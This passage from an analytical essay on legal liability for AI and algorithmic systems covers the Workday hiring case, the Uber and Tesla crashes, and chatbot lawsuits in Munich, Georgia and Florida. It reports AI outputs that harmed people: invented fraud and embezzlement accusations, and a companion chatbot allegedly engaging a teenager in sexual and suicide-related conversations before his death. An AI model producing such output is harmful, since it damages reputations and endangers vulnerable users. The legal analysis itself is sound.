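Workday disputes that it acts on its customers' behalf, which Chang treats as uncontested. In its 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruitment software to Microsoft Word, arguing that customers all buy the same off-the-shelf product and operate it themselves, and that Workday performs no service for them. It also denied that the software recommends or screens candidates, and said customers can read every application and ignore the AI features' output.

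Workday had another explanation for the rejections in the middle of the night. A customer can set the software to immediately email a rejection to everyone who is unwilling to relocate or lacks permission to work where the job is, without any AI. Lin had reasonably inferred from the timing of the emails Mobley received that the decisions were automated. But the timing does not show whether a learned score or an employer's own hand-written rule produced them, and under her test Workday would not be an agent if the employer's rule did. To prove his case, Mobley would need records of what happened to each application in addition to the emails.

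On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the collective. It says only 112 of the employers they applied to had switched on a disputed feature, while nearly 500 had not, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

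If those figures are correct, many of these people may not belong in the case. The figures are weak evidence on whether the tools discriminate, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing for discrimination would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared when a feature scored them. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. That could be a more serious problem for Mobley than the legal dispute about agency. Lin has not ruled on any of these points.

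### Whose criterion, and how much weight?

"Rote" sounds like a description of hand-written rules, and "participating" like a description of learned ones. Lin's own examples do not divide that way.

| Software | Who chose the criterion | Type of rule | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that removes everyone over forty | Employer | Hand-written | No |
| Program that pays women smaller pensions | Vendor | Hand-written | Yes |
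| Secret filter against Black colleges | Vendor | Hand-written | Yes |
| Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them | Mostly the vendor, through training | Learned | Yes |

The pension program and the college filter are as explicit as the spreadsheet, and the filter could be a single line of code. They differ from the spreadsheet because the vendor, not the employer, chose whom to disadvantage. The test therefore depends on who supplied the criterion, which is one sense of the rule's source, but not on whether people wrote the criterion out or training produced it.

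Weight alone does not explain the table either. The spreadsheet's output fully determines the outcome for an applicant over forty, yet its vendor is not an agent. Chang would presumably answer that the weight belongs to the employer's choice, not the vendor's. That is sensible, but a court must then decide whose criterion it was before it can measure the weight. Weight still matters as a second condition, because employers have hardly delegated their hiring to a vendor if their recruiters never look at its scores.

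Lin has partly set aside, for now, the question of how much weight employers give the scores. MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) quotes her view that the system's disparate impact is a common issue "regardless of the degree to which" particular employers rely on it. That may be true of the scores themselves, since a score that ranks older people lower does so whether or not a recruiter reads it. But it doesn't follow that the vendor is every employer's agent, or that a low score kept any particular applicant from getting a job.

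Learned policies will usually count as participating, because an employer cannot have set out a criterion that nobody wrote. Policies learned from the employer's own staff are harder to classify. Mobley alleged that some of the tools worked this way, which Workday denies. If most of a company's employees are under forty, such a model may favour younger applicants. Workday pointed out that the same method would favour people over forty at a company with an older workforce. Lin's test assumes that either the employer or the vendor set the criterion, but here the employer would have supplied the pattern without choosing it, and the vendor would have supplied the method without knowing what pattern it would find.

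With a language model, who supplies the standard could change from one vacancy to the next, even at the same employer. If a hospital tells the model to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the model applies the hospital's criterion. If the hospital asks for the strongest candidates, the developer's training supplies most of the standard, as it did when Fox asked ChatGPT about DEI without defining it. Workday already argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, since recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Lin will hear that argument on 9 March 2027.

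## Two car crashes, Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

Judge Lin had to ask whether Workday or its customers had supplied the criterion for a rejection. One company often supplies everything in a self-driving car, but the car combines two kinds of rule. Developers train part of the software to recognise what the sensors pick up, and engineers may write the rules for what the car does next.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software never recognised her as a pedestrian. A crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. Tesla's software detected a pedestrian and a parked car ahead but did not brake.

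### Six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence.

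| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
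| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

Uber almost certainly trained the classifier on labelled examples, as developers of such cars normally do. The NTSB describes what the classifier put out, not how Uber built it. What the system did with each label followed from explicit design choices:

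- It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was.
- It had no such expectation for pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.
- When a label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions.
- If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, it suppressed braking for one second, to check the hazard or let the operator take over.
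- If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

Discarding the earlier positions probably did the most harm. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a few seconds of positions would have shown where she was going, however the software labeled her. But each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

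The braking rules then used up the remaining time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was roughly 20 metres from her. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Because it could not stop in time, the software did not brake hard at all. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have cut the stopping distance to 21 metres. Brakes also take a moment to reach full force, so hard braking at that point might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her at well below 39 mph.

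Uber used the one-second delay because its system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for them is also dangerous. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while driving the car. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019).

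### One cause and several contributors

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last long glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She told investigators she had been using the system's tablet, but its records showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

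The Board also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and weak protection against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and the operator had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably affected by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Published federal guidance gave no means of evaluating an automated driving system.

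The NTSB criticised the two parts of the software differently. It found that the rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes had itself increased the risk. It faulted Uber for not managing the anticipated risk that the classifier would misclassify people. A system under development is expected to make mistakes, so the NTSB asked what else Uber had put in place to handle them.

The NTSB's findings did not settle who was liable, because the agency does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court ruled on whether the software was defective.

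In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road and did not do it, so the charge against her is not surprising. But she had no say in the braking delay, in switching off Volvo's system, or in Uber's earlier decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. Criminal negligence is usually easier to prove against one person on camera than against a company in which many people each made part of a decision. Proving it against Uber would have been about as hard if a learned policy had controlled the brakes.

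### The driver in Key Largo

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, which combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusted to traffic. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee had to keep watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

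Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph on the road where McGee crashed, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The car kept steering itself. McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was badly injured.

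McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely, but he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

The victims' side sued Tesla. McGee, who had already settled with them, was not a defendant, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* (2026). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that this case was harder for Tesla than an earlier Autopilot trial because Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. In the earlier trial, the claimant was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury sided with the company.

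### A defect that anyone could describe

The claimants' experts had trouble explaining why the car did not brake. One of them, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The claimants attributed this uncertainty to the "complex algorithms" that connected the systems. If their whole case had depended on that question, they might have lost.

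The claimants also made the simpler complaint that the car let McGee switch on automatic steering along an unlit two-lane country road, even though Tesla's manual restricted it to highways and other limited-access roads. Tesla could have used geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved areas. The claimants said General Motors already did this with a similar system, and the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

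Tesla also knew from its data that McGee often ignored the car's warnings. If a driver repeatedly failed to keep his hands on the wheel, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He usually pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again, on average within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second strikeout.

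Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the claimants, argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have lost Autopilot or paid more attention to keep it. Moore based his view of how a suspension affects drivers partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom let the jury hear this evidence, noting that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension.

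Florida uses both of the design-defect tests described earlier. Under the consumer expectations test, the claimants could point to the name "Autopilot" and to public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about its safety. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that only 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, so the survey is weak evidence of what an ordinary driver expected, though Musk's statements may have raised expectations in other ways.

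Under the risk-utility test, the alternative design for McGee's car could be just a map of permitted roads and a longer suspension of Autopilot. A juror can understand both without knowing how a neural network works. The claimants still needed experts to prove the defect and its link to the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a driver lost a separate New York case about a Tesla touchscreen because she had no expert, and that the court held that claims about complex vehicle software require one.

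### Warnings nobody read

The claim about warnings depended on what counts as an obvious danger. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury could find that danger was not obvious.

Bloom held that the messages on the car's display might be inadequate because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention it, repeatedly and in plain language, but McGee had never read it. Under Florida law, a driver's failure to read a warning normally defeats the claim, since a better warning would have gone unread too. The law makes an exception if the manufacturer's choices caused the driver not to read the warning. Tesla provided the manual on the car's touchscreen, where an expert said it was hard to find, so Bloom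 left the question to the jury.

The judge dismissed two other claims before trial, negligent misrepresentation and manufacturing defect (Stempel, 2025). The manufacturing defect claim would have required McGee's car to differ from Tesla's intended design. The jury therefore had to consider whether Tesla had designed a dangerous car or failed to warn about it, rather than whether this car had malfunctioned.

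### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, puts the award to Benavides's parents at $59 million. Tesla's share of that is about $19.5 million. Its share of Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which means the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. The whole calculation is:

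- total compensatory damages: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million;
- Tesla's share: 33 per cent of $129 million = about $42.6 million;
- punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million;
- total for Tesla: about $243 million.

Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Apportioning fault reduced the compensation by two-thirds, but the jury set the punitive damages separately.

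Juries do not publish reasons, but according to Marquette University Law School, this one probably accepted the complaints about where Autopilot could operate and how it monitored drivers. The school also notes suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. If those suggestions influenced the punitive award, much of what Tesla was ordered to pay had little to do with how the car drove.

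Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). It asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to a federal appeals court. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the features the claimants wanted were not standard then. Florida law does require courts to judge a design by the technology of its time. The claimants also said the car lacked automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups' argument is stronger against that feature than against geofencing, which at least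 one competitor already had. The groups add that such braking would cause false alarms. False alarms also led Uber to delay braking in Tempe, and better recognition software would reduce them in both cars.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also object that the punitive damages are almost five times the compensation. They want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive part to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive award would have to fall if the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cap it at about $128 million, but it could stand if the court used the full $129 million, which would raise the cap to $387 million.

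### Does the law reward opaque software?

Neither case suggests that a company could reduce its liability just by replacing code with a trained model. But Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, argues that product liability law may allow this. The argument is mainly about German and European law, and the EU has since adopted a new product liability directive. However, the argument relies on a risk-utility test much like Florida's.

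1. Software is "correct" if it does what its specification requires for every permitted input. Engineers can in principle prove this for a hand-written rule. They can only test a learned model, which gives them an error rate.
2. A known bug is usually cheap to fix, and in a car it can kill someone, so the risk-utility test favours fixing it. The legal scholars Marchant and Lindor had therefore argued in 2012 that almost any such bug would make the manufacturer liable.
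3. Finding the bug may have been expensive, but Lerch doubts that this would help the manufacturer. European law treats it as a separate defence, which applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A court would hardly accept that about a coding error.
4. No manufacturer can test a learned model in every possible traffic situation. The law can therefore demand only a reasonable amount of testing, and must tolerate some errors.
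5. A manufacturer that replaces its code with a learned model may thus exchange a duty to be correct for a duty to test.

Lerch worries that this could start a "race to the bottom". Suppose one driverless taxi has a hand-written rule for stop signs, with a bug that makes it miss one sign in ten million. A competitor's taxi learned to stop from recordings of human drivers and misses one in a million. The first taxi is ten times safer at stop signs, but its manufacturer would almost certainly be liable for every crash the bug caused, while the competitor could defend itself with its test results.

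Lerch limits the argument in two ways. First, a learned approximation is acceptable only if an exact solution would cost too much or take too long to compute. The competitor would therefore have to explain why it did not write a rule for stop signs, and an injured passenger could present the first taxi as the reasonable alternative design. Second, features required by law should normally be hand-written. Lerch's example is a German requirement that an autonomous vehicle enter a safe state if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules.

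These limits remove much of the incentive for tasks that people can specify exactly, such as obeying a speed limit. They help less with tasks like recognising a woman pushing a bicycle in the dark, because nobody knows how to write a complete rule for that. But manufacturers need machine learning for such tasks anyway, and would presumably use it even if the law treated both methods alike. Tesla later replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a learned model, and better driving is enough to explain that decision.

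The argument also depends on whether the cost of testing counts in the manufacturer's favour. If courts treated an untested situation like an undiscovered bug, the defence would be as strict for learned software as it is for code. Lerch thinks the more lenient approach is more likely but accepts that the question is open.

### Bad specifications in both cars

Neither crash was a direct test of Lerch's distinction, because the most damaging hand-written rules in both cars were correct in Lerch's sense. The engineers had accurately implemented bad specifications. As specified, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second and discarded an object's history when its label changed. Tesla's software, also as specified, let a driver restore Autopilot after a strikeout by starting a new drive. Lerch recognises that correct software can be defective because its specification is bad, but a manufacturer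 can specify a learned system badly too.

Uber would have gained little from blaming its classifier, because the NTSB treated misclassification as something the company should have expected and planned for, with an attentive operator and a second braking system. A court might have been more forgiving, since it would have applied a legal standard rather than recommended improvements. The usual answer to the responsibility gap still works well here, because plenty of people could have predicted that a test car would sometimes fail to recognise a pedestrian, even if nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact sequence of labels.

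In Key Largo, the system's opacity affected how the claimants argued more than whether they could win. They could not show why the car had failed to brake, so they focused on where Tesla let people use Autopilot and how it dealt with drivers who ignored the system. A company that trained its entire driving system from data would be open to the same complaints, because it would still have to decide where the system may operate, what to tell customers and how to respond to misuse.

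The source of the rule could matter more in a crash with no driver to monitor and no misuse to prevent. If a driverless taxi on an approved road hits someone because of a coding error, an expert can correct the line and replay the recorded sensor data, much as with an error in the points table. A learned model's mistake would be harder to attribute to poor testing or training, and Lerch's argument would then have consequences for the injured person.

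### Cars that write out their reasoning

No court appears to have decided a case about a car that drives by model-generated reasoning, though the technology exists. In 2024, researchers at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, described EMMA, a system built on Google's Gemini model that plans a car's path and can write out its reasoning first. Lerch would presumably class such a system as an approximation, because its developers can test it but cannot prove it correct.

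A car that wrote out its reasoning would give a claimant evidence that neither the Uber nor the Tesla case offered. If the log for the last second before a crash read "plastic bag ahead, continue", and the object was a child, a jury would understand that immediately. But the sentence might not describe what caused the car to continue, for the same reasons that ChatGPT's explanations might not have described why it flagged a grant. An expert could check by replaying the recording with the sentence changed to "child ahead". If the car still did not brake, the original sentence did not cause it to continue.

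## Chatbot output in three courts

A chatbot's text can itself do harm, unlike a car's written reasoning, which could be evidence about a crash. If a chatbot falsely calls a company a fraud, nobody chose the words, and usually nobody at the firm that runs it reads them before the user does. In the NEH case, officials had at least adopted ChatGPT's answers before acting on them.

A Munich court ordered Google to stop displaying false claims in an AI search summary because it regarded the summary as Google's own statement. In Georgia, OpenAI won a defamation case over an answer ChatGPT had invented. In Florida, a judge let a mother sue the makers of a companion chatbot under product liability law, and the parties settled before trial.

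### The wrong company in Munich

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests that word when a user types the name. Above the links, Google displayed an "AI Overview", a summary that a language model writes from web pages. The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

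German lawyers cite the judgment of 28 May 2026 as LG München I (2026), after the regional court that gave it. The overviews connected the publisher and a subsidiary with unrelated companies. Their main source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher. According to the overviews, the two publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and kept changing names so that customers could not trace them. One version added that the publishing house sent bills based on phone calls that had never happened.

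The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they used. They said that a search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked them for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

### Why the words were Google's own

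German law lets a victim demand an end to an unlawful interference without proving that anyone was careless, but it treats those who cause the interference directly more strictly than those who only contribute to it. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice classed search engines as contributors. They have to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, because the web would be unusable without them and they cannot check every page they link to.

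Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews. The Munich court refused, for these reasons:

- The overviews had their own wording and structure, including the advice at the end.
- They contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, above all the connection with the other companies.
- Google could compare an overview with its sources without having to contact anyone.
- People can find their way around the web without overviews.

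The judges also worried about a gap in liability. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some research to disprove. Judge Lin had a similar worry about a vendor that secretly filters job applicants.

Nobody at Google had approved these sentences, but the court attributed them to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. This reasoning is close to Hilbert's view that a company is accountable for a die it made and lets people roll. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual.

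The order is only an interim injunction. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but it owes no damages. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained. It rejected two of their requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collector, which they had not disproved and which the court did not consider damaging in itself. The other concerned a statement that did not appear in the overviews and that readers could at most have inferred.

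### "Users can check"

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people do not normally escape liability for a statement just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was also complete and contained no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

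Google also said there was no danger of repetition because machine learning had since changed the text. But Google had not signed a binding promise, and LG München I held that the algorithms might produce the old claims again. The court treated this unpredictability as a reason to grant the injunction, whereas Matthias thought a machine's unpredictability made it unfair to hold its maker responsible.

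By mid-June Google was set to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google told The Decoder that it designs overviews to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That describes these overviews poorly, even if it is Google's aim, because no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies.

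The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, supports the ruling. He contrasts a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. An overview rewrites other people's material, so he likens it to the newspaper. A company that hired people to write the same summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and he thinks a lighter rule for AI would reward companies for replacing those people. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes every search produces an overview. He also accepts that most of the errors are harmless.

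### A false answer that nobody believed

The Georgia case began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

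Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The company argued that ChatGPT was a tool and not a publisher, but Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that her one-page order gave little explanation. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered their evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), a reputation lawyer, notes that Cason gave three independent reasons for this ruling.

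1. **Meaning.** A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Cason asked about a reader in Riehl's position. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had read OpenAI's repeated warnings, and he knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began. Such a reader would not have believed the answer without checking it.
2. **Fault.** Walters had to show that OpenAI had been careless. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and did not challenge an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against such errors "industry-leading".
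3. **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. According to ABA Journal, he could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

The warnings helped OpenAI twice. They affected how a reader would understand the answer, and they were evidence that the company had taken care.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew ChatGPT would make things up. The judge replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," because OpenAI would be liable for every error no matter how hard it had tried to avoid mistakes (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

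This resembles Lerch's argument about cars. If a newspaper prints a false accusation, a court can ask whether the reporter checked it. Nobody at OpenAI could have checked the sentence about Walters before ChatGPT wrote it, so the judge considered what the company had done to reduce errors in general. A claimant who cannot point to a careless act behind one sentence must show that the whole process was careless, which is harder and more expensive. Actual malice would be even harder to prove, because no employee knew about the sentence. A claimant might get around both problems by reporting the error and showing that the company let it continue.

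Walters's case was too weak to be a good guide to stronger ones. Goldman, a law professor, doubts that much follows from it, but warns that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, cases like this can hardly ever succeed. He also points out that OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. Tedone expects warnings to carry less weight as people trust chatbots more. A better test may come from Ontario, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

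### Which parts of a chatbot are a product?

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play roles such as fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became intensely attached to one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

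The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled only on what Garcia was entitled to try to prove, as in *Mobley* at the same stage.

Character Technologies said that it provided a service, and that strict product liability covers only products. Florida's courts have adopted a legal text whose examples of products include items such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally do not count words and ideas as products, even when they come in physical form. But in an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The court accepted that the app was a product for the purposes of that claim.

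Judge Anne Conway applied the same division to the chatbot. These complaints were about the design of the app and could go ahead as product claims:

- it did not confirm users' ages;
- it had no mechanism for reporting problems;
- users could not exclude indecent content;
- the developer had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms.

Garcia also complained about sexual conversations and the characters' comments about suicide. Conway did not treat ideas and expressions as a product, but in her view the harmful exchanges were possible only because of the app's alleged defects, so the conversations could be part of how those defects caused harm.

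An age check is an explicit design choice that a jury can easily understand, like the geofencing that the Key Largo claimants said Autopilot needed.

The mannerisms, which included stuttering and sounds like "Uhm", are harder to classify because they are part of the text. Nobody wrote each "Uhm" by hand, but the developer could decide how human the characters should sound. If that is a design choice, a tendency to agree with a user in despair may be one too. Product liability could then cover much of what a chatbot writes, as long as the claimant objects to the tendency and not to a particular sentence. Conway did not have to decide whether it extends that far.

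The judge also let claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot on safety grounds, and that it later supplied computing power that Character.AI needed to run. Google answered that it had only invested in the company and provided services. Conway thought that, if the allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting the developer. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

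In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

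### Free speech without a speaker

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

Conway took her reasoning from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that favour a particular position, the algorithm carries out a person's choice to exclude a message, and the Constitution protects that choice. Barrett asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view if the owners instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and use the model to determine what counts. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example.

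Barrett's examples are almost exactly a hand-written rule and model-generated reasoning. Conway treated the difference as potentially decisive, and it counted against the company.

The Munich judges reasoned similarly. They classified some of the overview's claims as opinions, so they had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. They saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business.

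The sentence counted as Google's own when the publishers wanted it removed, but not when Google wanted to defend it. Google might fairly complain about this, but the two positions are compatible because an injunction requires only that Google caused the interference and can stop it, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold opinions. This argument is weaker where the law also protects readers, because a reader may value a text whoever or whatever wrote it. Conway's provisional view may therefore not survive in other American courts.

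### Why the results differed

| | Munich | Georgia | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Order to stop damaging a business's reputation | Defamation damages | Product liability and negligence |
| Need to prove carelessness? | No | Yes, and actual malice | Not for strict product liability |
| Stage | Interim order | Judgment on the evidence, without trial | Request to dismiss; allegations assumed true |
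| Audience | Anyone who made the search | One sceptical journalist | The boy himself |
| Result | Google lost; appeal planned | OpenAI won | Most claims allowed; settled |

Much of the difference comes from what each claimant asked for. If Walters had sued in Munich for an order to stop the false claim, he would not have had to prove carelessness or financial loss. OpenAI's warnings might still have helped its defense, since the Munich court noted that the overview had no warnings.

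The publishers would also have had a better case in Georgia than Walters did. Ordinary users could see the overview. According to the publishers, Google was still displaying a similar text eight days after their first complaint, which would be some evidence of carelessness. To recover money, they would still have needed to address the question of damage.

It is less clear how much depends on whether a firm publishes text or supplies a tool. The Munich court relied on something like this distinction when it treated overviews differently from links. Cason compared OpenAI with "a reasonable publisher", but Walters would have lost for the reasons she gave even if ChatGPT were plainly a publisher. Arguing that a chatbot is a tool is also risky for a company. If the court agrees, the company is closer to admitting that it sells a product, and someone injured by the product may not have to prove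 carelessness. Someone who suffered only reputational harm would gain little, because product liability seldom covers that harm.

If employees had written all these texts in advance, Google would probably still have lost in Munich, since the sentences would have been even more obviously its own. Walters could have asked who wrote the accusation and what that person knew, but his case would still have failed because he admitted that he suffered no damage. In Florida, Garcia could have made the same complaint about missing age checks, but Character Technologies would have had a stronger claim that its scripts were protected speech. The lack of a human author therefore made it harder for Walters to prove fault and for Character Technologies to invoke free speech.

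### The English legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement on AI liability in England covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Six lawyers drafted it with advice from a wider group of experts.

The statement defines AI by its autonomy, meaning that its outputs are unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control over it. This definition would exclude the points table in the benefits example but clearly include the language model. The source of the rule therefore strongly affects whether the statement applies. It has much less effect on who is liable, because the Taskforce expects ordinary English law to handle autonomous systems. A California statute bars defendants from using autonomy as a defence.

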